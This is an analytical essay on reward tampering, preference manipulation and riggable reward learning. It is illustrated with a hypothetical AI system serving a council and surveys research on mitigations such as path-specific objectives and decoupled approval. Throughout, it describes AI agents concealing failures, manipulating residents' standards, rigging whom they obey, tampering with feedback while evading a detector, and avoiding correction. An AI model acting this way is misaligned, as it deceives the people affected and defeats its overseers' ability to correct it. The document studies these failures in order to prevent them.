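Everitt and Hutter's definitions of tampering both refer to what somebody intended. The user hopes that the reward program will match the intended reward function as long as certain conditions hold, and an agent tampers with the program if it influences it by making one of those conditions fail. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on the parameter squares. The definition of input tampering similarly allows the relationship between what the program observes and the facts that matter for the task to vary somewhat, for instance when the agent turns its head. The agent tampers only if it pushes that relationship outside the intended range.

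Everitt and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify reward function tampering from a standard Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It specifies the states of the world, the agent's actions, how each action changes the state, and the rewards. In that model, the agent that flips the parameters has found a good policy. To call this tampering, somebody has to add that the two squares represent the user's wishes and that the agent was supposed to leave them alone.

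For the council's system, the verdict on each action changes with the intended task.

| Action | If the task is to govern well | If the task is to win acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Reform | Success | Success, provided residents notice |
| Conceal failures | Tampering | Success |
| Persuade people to expect less | Tampering | Success |
| Alter the survey | Tampering | Tampering |

Suppose the press officer asked for trust in the council and the system produced it by hiding the waiting times. She can't accuse it of tampering, since trust is what she asked for. If she objects, she must have had a further condition in mind, perhaps that residents should be able to learn about failures from somebody other than the system. We can call this tampering only if we state when residents' belief is supposed to count, just as we need the rule about the parameter squares to call something tampering in the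 grid.

A council worried about unpaid taxes might be content for residents to believe in its legitimacy because of a cover-up. The system would then have done its intended task and still deceived the residents. Reward tampering leaves the designer's task undone, whereas manipulation wrongs the people whose minds the system changes, and can do so on the designer's orders. The tampering framework was built to protect a user's intentions from an agent, and it doesn't cover a third party whom the user and the agent both mislead.

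Even designers with a clear task in mind may fail to convey it through the reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* considers an agent that must infer its goal from its observations. The designers send a large reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. A reward of 0.7 after a good month fits equally well whether the goal is residents' acceptance or the number in the polling office's file. A month in which the file differed from residents' actual acceptance would not help the designers, because the reward would match the file.

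### The same question about satisfied users

Researchers who study recommender systems and AI assistants have encountered this problem in systems rewarded for users' satisfaction rather than their acceptance. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more "likes". They count this as tampering only on the assumption that the algorithm is meant to serve useful content, not just to collect likes.

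Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that the resemblance to reward function tampering is misleading. They define *user tampering* as a recommender's manipulation of a user's opinions to increase long-term engagement. The recommender's reward function is a fixed program that turns clicks into numbers, and the user is part of the environment. Changing her opinions changes how she responds to the next recommendation, so they call this transition tampering, after the part of the model that describes how one state leads to another.

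Their other reason, which applies more directly to the council, is that the model of reward function tampering assumes an intended reward function that the agent's actions don't affect. In the grid, the user goes on wanting diamonds however often the agent flips the parameters, so the corrupted program can always be compared with what the user wants. A media user's interests aren't fixed in this way, because the recommendations change them. The same is true of a resident's standard. Once the system has persuaded her to expect less, she no longer holds an uncorrupted standard to compare the new one with. This makes lowering the standard less like flipping a parameter than it first seems, and Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that several proposed remedies for reward function tampering don't carry over to users.

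They also offer a definition that doesn't rely on an intended task. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if its policy differs, in some situation, from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. This definition is too broad for the council's system. If announcements could not change anyone's beliefs, a system trained on the survey reward would have no reason to publish an accurate list of repairs, so publishing one would count as exploitation, as the cover-up would.

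*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health earns more reward than encouraging good habits. So it supports her unhealthy eating, and Alice ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have found this horrifying. Carroll and colleagues ask which of a person's preferences should have "authority and legitimacy" when an AI system can influence them.

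Their mathematical model extends the Markov decision process by letting the person's way of evaluating things change over time. They write θ_t for her cognitive state at time t, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R with the subscript θ_t for the reward function that goes with it. An agent that maximises

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

gets credit at each step according to how the person evaluates that step at the time. (Here s_t is the state of the world and a_t the agent's action.) The council's survey reward has this form if residents take the place of the single user, since each month's score depends on what they believe and require that month.

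In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him some. But they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system earns 100 points each time it shows him more. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert him. The same numbers can also describe swimming lessons, which Bob dreads at first, then comes to love, and is glad somebody pushed him into. Disregarding his later ratings seems right in the first case, but less clearly so in the second. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may sometimes fail to determine which evaluation should count. Everitt and Hutter's grid had the same problem, and so does the council's case, where an honest account of what clinics cost lowers the standard by the same amount as frightening stories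 about collapsed regions.

One way to avoid judging the content of a change is to limit its size. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats changes in preferences as natural and proposes a cap on how far, and how quickly, a system may shift them compared with a baseline. Such a cap would let the system lower residents' standard by a few hundredths a month but not from 0.4 to 0.15 at once. However, it would treat the cost account and the frightening stories alike. Somebody also has to choose the baseline, which under the proposal depends on cultural and developmental context. For education, the paper suggests a human tutor as the baseline, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a region's residents forming a view of their government.

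### An AI that learns whom to obey

The argument so far applies to a system that gets more reward the more people accept the council. In the pointer design, the system instead obeys whichever body residents accept, and their acceptance is evidence of what its objective should be. The danger is that the system can influence this evidence, although the design looks safer because acceptance itself earns no reward.

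The forum post *rigging is a form of wireheading* gives a small example of how this happens. A bot guards the private part of an online forum and earns reward for admitting users who are entitled to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. If the bot can only ask users for the password, it learns a fact about them. If it can send any message, it earns the most reward by telling everyone the password and then letting them in. The council's system is like the bot that can send any message, because it writes the announcements that residents read before they decide whom to accept.

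*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory for an agent that has to learn its reward function while already acting to maximise it. The paper uses the example of a child who decides between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor by asking one parent. The parent's answer becomes the child's objective. It is easier to succeed in banking, so the child would score 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor.

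Imagine first that the parents agree with each other, but the child doesn't know whether they agree on banking or on medicine. It makes no difference whom the child asks, since either parent will reveal the same fact. This learning process is *uninfluenceable*. The right objective depends only on how the world already is, and the child's actions can do no more than provide evidence about it. In symbols, with μ standing for a way the world might be, h for the full record of the agent's actions and observations, and R for a reward function,

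$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's experience h affects how likely it thinks each possible world is, but within each world the probability of R is fixed.

Now let the child know that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The child picks the career by picking the parent. This process is *riggable*, and Armstrong and colleagues remark that it isn't really learning at all. They call a process *unriggable* if the agent cannot push the expected result in either direction. To state this exactly, let e(h) be the average of the possible reward functions after the record h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

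$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. A child whose parents answer independently, each with an even chance of either career, has an unriggable process, because asking either one gives banking a probability of one half. It is still influenceable. When the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask decides the career, so the state of the world alone doesn't fix it.

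Riggable learning can make an agent act against every objective it might end up with. Suppose that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses the child one point either way. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 that comes from asking the father. Yet by either career's objective, asking her is one point worse than asking him. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

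### Two rival councils

Armstrong and his co-authors don't discuss governments, but their arithmetic applies to them too. Suppose two councils, A and B, compete for acceptance in the region, and the AI system obeys whichever one residents accept. Council A's programme is easy to carry out, so obeying A is worth 10 to the system, while B's programme is difficult and obeying B is worth 1. If the system stays out of the contest, A wins with probability 0.4. A publicity campaign for A would guarantee that A wins, but it would use staff and equipment that either council would have put to use, so obeying either one would be worth 2 less.

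| | Score if the system obeys A | Score if the system obeys B | Probability that A wins | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Campaign | 8 | −1 | 1 | 8 |

Without the campaign, the system expects 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. With the campaign, it expects 10 − 2 = 8, so it campaigns.

The campaign lowers the score by 2 under either council, so a system that engineers had permanently assigned to A would skip it and keep its 10 points, and one permanently assigned to B would skip it too. The campaign benefits only a system whose assignment is still open, because it replaces a likely score of 1 with a certain score of 8. It raises the chance of assignment to A by 0.6, and A gives 9 points more than B, so it is worth running as long as it lowers the score by less than 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 points.

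The system can do all this without disobeying. After the campaign, residents do accept A, and the system follows A's instructions as its designers told it to. But in six cases out of ten, the residents would have chosen B without the campaign. The 10 and the 1 measure only how well the system could score on each programme, not which council would govern better.

The designers could try to remove the incentive by rescaling the scores so that obeying B is also worth 10, and there would then be nothing to gain from the campaign. But the learning process would still be riggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable process, there is some reassignment of the reward functions under which the best policy is certain to sacrifice reward, and that under an unriggable process the best policy never does. The rescaling would work only until B revised its programme or a third council entered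 the contest.

A riggable process can also reward an agent for not finding out what its objective should be. Armstrong and colleagues put the career example on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side, and trained simple agents on it. In one version, both parents would answer "doctor". Until the agent asked, its objective was an even mixture of the two careers, so the money was worth 5, half its full reward of 10. The agent learned to go straight to the money without asking either parent. The council's system could do the equivalent by postponing the poll. If the designers' rule weighs A and B equally until a poll takes place, carrying out A's programme without a poll earns 5, while a poll that shows B ahead leaves only 1 to be earned.

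### Why an unriggable process can still go wrong

Making the process unriggable would stop the system from campaigning for A in the example, but it would not stop every kind of interference. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a game of chess. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its objective is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two objectives but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. With or without the swap, there is an even chance that its objective will be a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by making the swap, because it is much easier to lose a game of chess on purpose than to win one.

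The trick works because the coin decides both the agent's objective and how hard each objective is to achieve. The same could happen with the councils. Say that A promises to secure the water supply and B promises flood defences, and that residents decide between them by looking at a public display of reservoir levels. Dry and wet years are equally likely. In a dry year residents accept A, and the system faces the hard job of finding water, worth 1. In a wet year they accept B, and the system faces the hard job of holding back the floods, also worth 1. But the system can rewire the display before the year begins, though not afterwards. If it wires the display backwards, residents accept B in a dry year and A in a wet one. Each council still wins half the time, but the system now scores 10 either way, because flood defences hold without any work when there is no rain, and nobody runs short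 of water in a wet year.

An uninfluenceable process would rule this out as well. The system could discover which council residents accept but could not change the answer, as if everyone had cast a sealed ballot before the engineers switched it on. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process which humans can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable one requires its designers to settle a great deal in advance. But residents may later change their minds. The pointer design was meant to let the system switch to an elected assembly when residents did, whereas the sealed ballots would tie it to the interim council.

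## Scoring actions against frozen or counterfactual beliefs

The sealed ballots protect residents' choice because the system's objective depends on what they thought before it could influence them. Designers can apply the same idea without a vote by letting the system keep talking to residents but calculating its score as if nothing it did had changed their beliefs. Persuading residents to expect less would then do nothing to raise its score.

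The strongest case for keeping acceptance in the objective is probably that designers don't have to decide what residents ought to believe. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, point out how hard it would be to write down which of a person's preferences are desirable. They would rather give a system no incentive to influence preferences than an incentive to encourage the right ones.

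### Cutting the arrows

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Specifying a reward can be hard because nobody has a defensible ranking of the possible beliefs. It can also be hard because designers may want to keep roles apart, much as a society may ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. Both reasons seem to apply to the council's system, whose job is to run services while residents judge the council.

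A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen arrows of the diagram. To protect a delicate variable, Farquhar and colleagues cut every arrow into it from the agent's present and later actions. They also cut the arrows into it from the rest of the world, because otherwise the agent could change the world to change people's minds. Arrows out of the delicate variable stay, so residents' beliefs can still affect the score.

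The designers cut these arrows only in the model they use to calculate the score. In the region itself, the announcements still change what people think.

The score of an action a is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

Here Z is the delicate variable, and ā is a default action, such as doing nothing. Z with the subscript ā is the value that Z would have had under the default action, π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and U is total utility, as before. So the score is the utility that action a would bring if the delicate variable took the value it would have had under the default. (The full definition also subtracts the utility of the default action, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

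Suppose the designers protect residents' standard and choose doing nothing as the default, under which the standard stays at 0.4. If the system persuades people to expect less, their actual standard falls to 0.15, but the score still uses 0.4. Acceptance is then scored as 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.5 instead of 0.75.

Scoring actions this way removes the incentive because it is the same as calculating ordinary utility in a modified model, where every variable that depended on Z depends on Z's default value instead. A policy that is optimal under the path-specific objective is therefore an ordinary optimal policy for the modified model, and designers can read its incentives from the modified diagram. That diagram has no directed path from the decision to Z, so by the test in *Agent Incentives* there is no instrumental control incentive on Z.

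The agent may still change Z by accident, so the method also needs what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that unintended changes to Z are unlikely to do harm.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. Pushing the person into the river earns nothing itself but clears the short route, so an ordinary agent does it and collects 10.

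Now suppose the person's position is the delicate variable, and the score uses their position at the moment of decision. The person then counts as standing on the path whatever the agent does, so barging and then taking the short way scores 0. The agent takes the long way, which scores 1.

The agent still responds to changes it didn't aim to cause. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version that took a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by chance and then took the short way, so its average reward was 1.43 instead of 1. A council system built on the same principle would have no reason to lower residents' standard, but if residents came to ask for less after a bad harvest, it could work with the standard they now held.

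In a world this simple, the designers could also have prevented the barging with a penalty. With the path-specific objective, though, they don't have to think of the penalty beforehand or decide how large it should be. They only have to specify that the agent may not use the person's position as a means to its goal.

### Three ways to fill in the protected variable

To calculate the score, designers need a value for the delicate variable under the default. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to get one:

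- **The current value.** The designers record the variable when the agent decides and assume that it stays there. This makes sense if they can observe it and expect it to change little.
- **A rule for how it tends to change.** If standards in the region usually rise by 0.01 a month, the designers can add 0.01 for each month ahead. They need to know the natural trend, but they don't need to model what causes it.
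- **A simulation under a trusted default policy.** The designers choose a policy they consider harmless, such as publishing only raw service statistics, and simulate how the variable would develop if the system followed it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole region.

Whichever method designers use, the value they fill in for people's beliefs must not depend on anything the agent's action affects. If they fill in the beliefs that the agent's own policy would produce, they get back the ordinary objective and its incentives.

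Experiments alone can supply the scores only when the effects last one time step. Mending a water main improves the supply directly, but it also changes residents' opinion of the council, which may affect whether they pay the levy that funds next month's repairs. The protected objective should count the first effect and leave out the second. To measure the first alone, an experimenter would need a region where water flowed as if the main had been mended but residents viewed the council as if it were still broken. Farquhar and colleagues therefore calculate the effects in simulation, where the designers can set each variable as they like.

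### Earlier designs as special cases

Several designs that researchers had proposed separately turn out to differ mainly in what they fill in.

A frozen preference model uses the current value. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt and colleagues) proposes one for the recommendation algorithm that earns reward for clicks. The designers reward the algorithm for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. Changing the user's opinions no longer helps, because the model doesn't change with them. The algorithm still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it delivers posts that the user wanted. However, the model must predict what the user would have clicked originally, rather than what she clicks after a month of the algorithm's posts. The paper suggests training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own. For the council,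 this would mean a model of how residents judged governments before the system began writing to them.

*Current-reward-function optimisation* also uses the current value, but protects the reward function. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it for programs that can rewrite their own code, including the part that computes their reward. An agent that decides at time k would ordinarily maximise

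$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

where S is the state of the world and Θ with the subscript t stands for the settings of the reward function at time t. Schmidhuber's agent uses today's settings for the whole future:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Under this rule, the system that could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist would judge every later step by Bob's present dislike of conspiracy theories, and would leave him alone. (It would also keep him out of the swimming pool.)

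In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent's behavior depends heavily on whether it plans for later changes to its reward function. If it does, it has reason to prevent them, because its later self would otherwise pursue something else. On the grid with the rocks and diamonds, it walks around the user to avoid being corrected and goes on gathering rocks. If the agent instead chooses each action as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions too, it has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the parameter squares. It gets corrected on the way and gathers diamonds. By analogy, a council system that planned for changes in residents' standard would have reason to manipulate residents to keep that standard from rising, perhaps by leaving news of better-run regions out of its announcements.

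The guarantee also assumes that the reward function is private to the agent, meaning that it doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. Residents' standard isn't private. If residents who accept the council are more willing to pay the levy, a lower standard brings in money to mend pipes. Current-reward-function optimisation fixes the standard only in the calculation of the reward, so the system would still gain by lowering it to raise money from the levy. The path-specific objective removes this incentive too, because it replaces the standard with the default value everywhere in the model, including where the standard affects who pays.

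Counterfactual reward uses a simulation of what would happen under a default policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an envelope into which somebody will put a written reward function an hour from now. If designers tell an agent to maximise the function in the envelope, the agent can write its own. Forging a message is useless if they instead tell it to maximise the function somebody would have put there had they never switched the agent on, because the forgery is no evidence of what that function would have been.

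In a test on the version of the career grid where both parents would answer "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking and took the money. The counterfactual agent's objective was set by what the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. This agent went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9 by the correct objective, while the ordinary agent earned −0.1.

The same construction would stop the publicity campaign for Council A. The system would obey whichever council residents would have accepted if it had stayed out of the contest. That council is A with probability 0.4, whether or not the system campaigns. Campaigning would score 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−1) = 2.6, and staying out would score 4.6.

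However, Everitt and colleagues warn that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. For example, the system's own blunder with the water supply might turn residents against the interim council and lead them to regard an elected assembly as their rightful government. Without the system there would have been no blunder, so the counterfactual residents would still accept the council, and the system would go on obeying it.

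### Asking about a different action

Another way to stop an action from improving its own evaluation is to collect feedback on a different action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor how good the other would be. Training then adjusts only the probability of the action the supervisor evaluated.

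Suppose the council's system publishes a flattering bulletin, and everyone who reads it rates everything 0.2 higher. If the system asked for ratings of the bulletin, the bulletin would receive the extra 0.2. Under *decoupled approval*, the system instead asks for ratings of a different action, such as sending a repair crew to the harbour, and that proposal receives the extra 0.2. Because the two actions are chosen independently, the bonus is equally likely to go to any proposal, and it cancels out over many rounds. Farquhar and colleagues class this as a simulated default in which the default policy is the agent's own policy, sampled afresh.

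Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated building where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's feedback, and the agent could push the blocks. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent tampered with them in 78% of episodes and collected an average return of 1.0. Two versions of decoupled approval tampered in 6% and 12% of episodes, with returns of 13.7 and 11.9. An agent that received the true rewards directly disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes and reached 14.8. The researchers also penalised an agent whenever a detector noticed tampering, but it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. That result favours removing the incentive to tamper over trying to detect tampering.

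The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so its approval was accurate by construction. The mathematical guarantee also holds only if tampering shifts the feedback on every possible question by the same amount, and Uesato and colleagues say that many realistic kinds of tampering don't. A bulletin that puts everyone in a good mood might come close to such a uniform shift. But stories about regions where government has collapsed would raise approval of new checkpoints much more than approval of new clinics, so a system that often proposed checkpoints would benefit from having told those stories.

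### The four actions again

The table below shows the council system's scores, recalculated under four versions of the objective. In all four, the designers also protect the polling office's figure, so the system gains nothing by altering the survey.

| Action | Original survey reward | Believed conduct and standard frozen | Only the standard frozen | Actual conduct against frozen standard | Actual conduct against counterfactual standard |
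|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Reform | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Conceal failures | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Persuade people to expect less | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Alter the survey | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Freezing all of residents' beliefs is the easiest to carry out, since it takes only one survey before the system starts work. But every action then scores 0.5, so the objective gives the system no reason to do anything. The agent in the ice-cream example can earn a reward without using the person's position, but in the council's diagram, good government affects the score only through what residents believe about it. Cutting the arrows into believed conduct therefore removes the incentive for reform as well as the incentive for concealment.

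Freezing only the standard removes the reward for persuasion, but concealment still scores higher than reform, 0.7 to 0.6. The designers would have to know residents' standard separately from their opinion of the council. A question such as "Does the council have the right to govern?" can't separate the two, because residents may answer no because they have a high standard or because they have heard bad news.

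The third version compares residents' standard with how well the council actually governs. Reform scores 0.6 and everything else 0.5, so this is the first version that ranks the actions as the designers wanted. Besides cutting arrows, the designers have to add one from conduct straight to the score, which requires a measure of conduct that doesn't rely on residents' opinions or the system's own reports. Auditors could time the clinic queues and test the water. They would also have to measure what residents care about, or the comparison would mean little.

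The resulting number is an estimate of how many residents would accept the council if they knew how it governs and judged it by the standard they already held. This is close to David Beetham's view that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs can justify it. A resident who accepts the council because she has never heard of its bribes would count against it.

Farquhar and colleagues define their objective for any choice of arrows, so the designers could compromise by cutting the direct arrow from the system's action to believed conduct and keeping the arrow from conduct to believed conduct. Reform would earn 0.6 because residents would notice the shorter queues for themselves, while concealment would earn 0.5. Instead of auditors, the designers would need a model of what residents would conclude about the council from the ordinary flow of information, without the system's announcements.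 The system would still have an incentive to improve what residents notice, so it might resurface the main road before replacing a corroded pipe under it.

Freezing the standard at 0.4 ignores any change that would have happened anyway. Suppose a neighbouring region opens new clinics, and residents' standard would have risen to 0.45 if the designers had never switched the system on. Against this counterfactual standard, reform scores 0.55 and doing nothing scores 0.45. The designers need to know everything the previous version required, plus how opinion in the region would have developed without the system. Nobody can observe that, but they might estimate it from similar regions or from a simulation.

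The extra effort doesn't change the ranking here, because the formula subtracts the same 0.45 from every action's score. It would matter if the council could collect a new levy only while the score was at least 0.5, because an idle council would pass against the frozen standard and fail against the counterfactual one.

If residents hold a separate standard for each service, the choice of baseline can also change which reform the system prefers. In one example, acceptance is 0.5 plus the smaller of two gaps, one for water and one for clinics, each gap being the service's quality minus its standard. Both services have a quality of 0.4, and the system can raise one of them by 0.1. With frozen standards of 0.4 for water and 0.35 for clinics, it scores 0.55 by improving water and 0.5 by improving clinics. With counterfactual standards, where the standard for clinics rises to 0.45 and the standard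 for water stays at 0.4, it scores 0.45 by improving water and 0.5 by improving clinics, so it prefers to improve clinics.

Designers also have to decide which beliefs to protect, and Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a complicated ethical choice. If designers protected everything residents believe, including that the tap water is safe, the system would earn no credit for a notice telling people to boil it. The notice prevents illness only by changing a belief, and the score would be calculated as if that belief had stayed the same. So designers need to separate beliefs about the water from beliefs about the council, although a notice about contaminated water is bound to affect both.

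### When to record the standard

The designers may want to record the standard again every month, so that the score reflects changes of mind that residents reach for their own reasons. This is safe only if they handle later months correctly.

Suppose they measure actual conduct against the standard recorded at the start of each month, and train the system to maximise its total score over six months. In the first month, persuading people to expect less earns 0.5, the same as doing nothing. But every later month is scored against the new standard of 0.15, so the system earns 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.75 in each of the remaining five. Its total is 4.25, compared with 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 for reform. The system therefore has an incentive to lower the standard again, even though the standard is frozen within each month.

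The path-specific objective avoids this by scoring all six months against the standard in place when the system makes its decision. Persuasion then earns 3.0 and reform 3.6. The system decides again the next month using a newly recorded standard, but it never gets credit in advance for changing that standard.

The designers could instead train the system to plan only one month ahead, using the method in *MONA*. A system that ignores later months would neglect slow projects, such as a water main that takes three months to replace. *MONA* therefore adds a second reward for *non-myopic approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. An official who understands the project would approve the first month's digging, and the system would be rewarded immediately. It would have no reason to pursue a long campaign whose purpose the official can't see, because the campaign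 would bring no extra reward. The method doesn't prevent tricks that earn reward within a month, such as concealing failures, so designers would have to deal with those by other means. The official also has to make the estimate without relying on the system's own announcements.

### A recent implementation

Current-reward-function optimisation was mostly theory until recently. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) implements it as an addition to standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. These algorithms learn from stored experiences, each recording a situation, an action, the reward and what happened next. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method copies the agent and forecasts two short training runs, one with the experience and one without it. It scores the two resulting policies with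 the agent's current estimate of what is worth achieving, which stays frozen during the comparison, and stores the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the frozen estimate is. If it never misjudges a policy's true value by more than ε, each of the two forecasts is off by at most ε, and their difference by at most 2ε. The method therefore rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε, and accepts any that would raise it by more than 2ε.

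Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four small grids, including a version of the rocks and diamonds, and on three simulated robots that could collect unearned bonuses, two through a faulty sensor and one through a hidden button. The ordinary algorithms learned to collect the false rewards. The protected agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, but their training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks.

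In one of the grids, an agent has to water tomatoes, but stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered to it. The method prevented the agent from using the bucket only when the researchers scored the forecasts with a model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. Freezing the idea of what is worth achieving didn't help when the deluded agent still supplied the facts. The council's auditors would have the same role as the accurate model.

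The researchers also tried freezing the learned reward model without checking new experiences. Agents trained this way matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but their performance collapsed where the frozen model contained errors. In one run with a simulated robot, the predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve while its true performance got much worse. A council that froze a badly measured standard would risk a similar failure, since the system would have reason to find cases where the recorded standard differs from the real one.

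None of the seven tasks includes a person whose opinions the agent can change. The method also needs some initial experience free of reward hacking, so that the agent can learn what the task is. On one grid, 300 steps of such training were enough, but without any, the agent did no better than the unprotected one. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences. For the council, the equivalent would be records of what residents required and how well they were governed before the system wrote its first announcement.

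## Treating acceptance as evidence instead of as the goal

Every objective in the previous section gives the system credit for acceptance in some form. Designers could instead give acceptance no value in itself. Then the council has the right to govern only if it meets some other condition, such as ruling honestly or having residents' consent. The survey is useful as evidence because people are more likely to accept a council that meets the condition than one that doesn't.

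A nurse who knows that a child held the thermometer against a lamp learns nothing about the child's fever from the reading. Likewise, the designers should discount any acceptance that the council or its AI system has produced.

### The critical theory principle

Political philosophers reached a similar conclusion without thinking about AI. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, Bernard Williams (2005) says the first political question is how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions for cooperation. A state that answers it by terrorising some of its subjects has become part of the problem it was meant to solve. Williams therefore requires a state to justify its power to every subject over whom it claims authority, which he calls the Basic Legitimation Demand. A state can't meet this demand by saying "We are strong enough to make you obey", because power alone cannot justify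 its own use.

Acceptance doesn't settle whether a state has met the demand for justification. Anyone with a grievance can ask for a justification, however good the government is, and people whom a state has drilled into obedience may never ask for one. Williams endorses the principle that acceptance of a justification "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the ..." that the justification is meant to support. He says this may be called the critical theory principle, after the tradition of social thought that studies how people come to accept their own domination.

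Williams thinks the principle is sound but hard to apply, because somebody has to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power. He considers it easy to judge a dominated group's belief that its race or sex justifies its disadvantages. Most cases are harder, since existing power has helped to shape nearly all political belief. Williams writes that everyone's convictions are to a great degree the product of earlier historical conditions and an obscure mixture of beliefs, passions and interests, but he doesn't conclude that we should give them up. If the principle discounted every belief that power had influenced, almost no acceptance would count as evidence, in the council's region or elsewhere.

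Suppose four residents accept the council. The first has seen what its patrols do to critics, the second learned to respect it from a school textbook it commissioned, the third read the AI system's bulletins, and the fourth has had clean water since the council repaired the water main. The council's power helped produce all four beliefs, including the fourth, because the council needed power to raise a levy and repair the main. But an objective that excluded the fourth resident's belief would leave out evidence of good government.

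The word "coercive" is also a problem. A bulletin forces nobody to do anything, so a strict reading of the principle would miss most of what the council's system does. The political theorist Enzo Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, thinks the principle should also cover noncoercive political power. Even then, it would apply only to acceptance produced by the power seeking justification. In the earlier example of rival councils, the system campaigned for Council A before A had any power over residents. Williams's principle doesn't clearly exclude the acceptance A won this way, although that acceptance is no better as evidence than acceptance A had produced for itself.

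### Judges in their own case

Rossi uses academic publishing to explain why acceptance that a powerful group produces for itself should count for less. A scholar may well be the best critic of her own paper, but a journal editor would be reckless to rely on her review of it. The review might be correct, but self-review is not a reliable way to find out. Rossi thinks the same applies to powerful groups that spread stories about why their power is justified. He proposes that social scientists measure how well a government's conduct matches the values of the people it rules, then filter out support that rests on such stories. One of his examples is apartheid South Africa, whose official account of ethnic origins was easy to refute with historical and ethnographic evidence.

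Rossi's main opponents on this point are Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene, who follow Weber. They hold that political domination is legitimate when rulers act in line with their subjects' values and the subjects see that they do, even if the rulers have worked to maintain that perception. They argue that Williams has no good way to exclude acceptance that power has produced. He could say that using power to influence beliefs is wrong, but that is a moral claim, and he didn't want his account to rest on a morality prior to politics. He could say that such acceptance is incompatible with politics by definition, but that would assume what he needs to prove.

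Rossi replies that people need a reasonably accurate picture of society to tell whether the first political question has been answered. An apparently peaceful order may be a war that one side has won and then disguised, and the losers may be unable to detect this if the winners also shape what everyone else knows. Rossi accepts that power will always affect how people see their society, and asks how far those effects can be reduced. For the council, this suggests having somebody other than the AI system write announcements, even though the council's textbooks would remain.

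In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Aytac (2021) also treats the critical theory principle as a standard for beliefs, but argues that it conflicts with Williams's aim of deriving political norms from political life itself.

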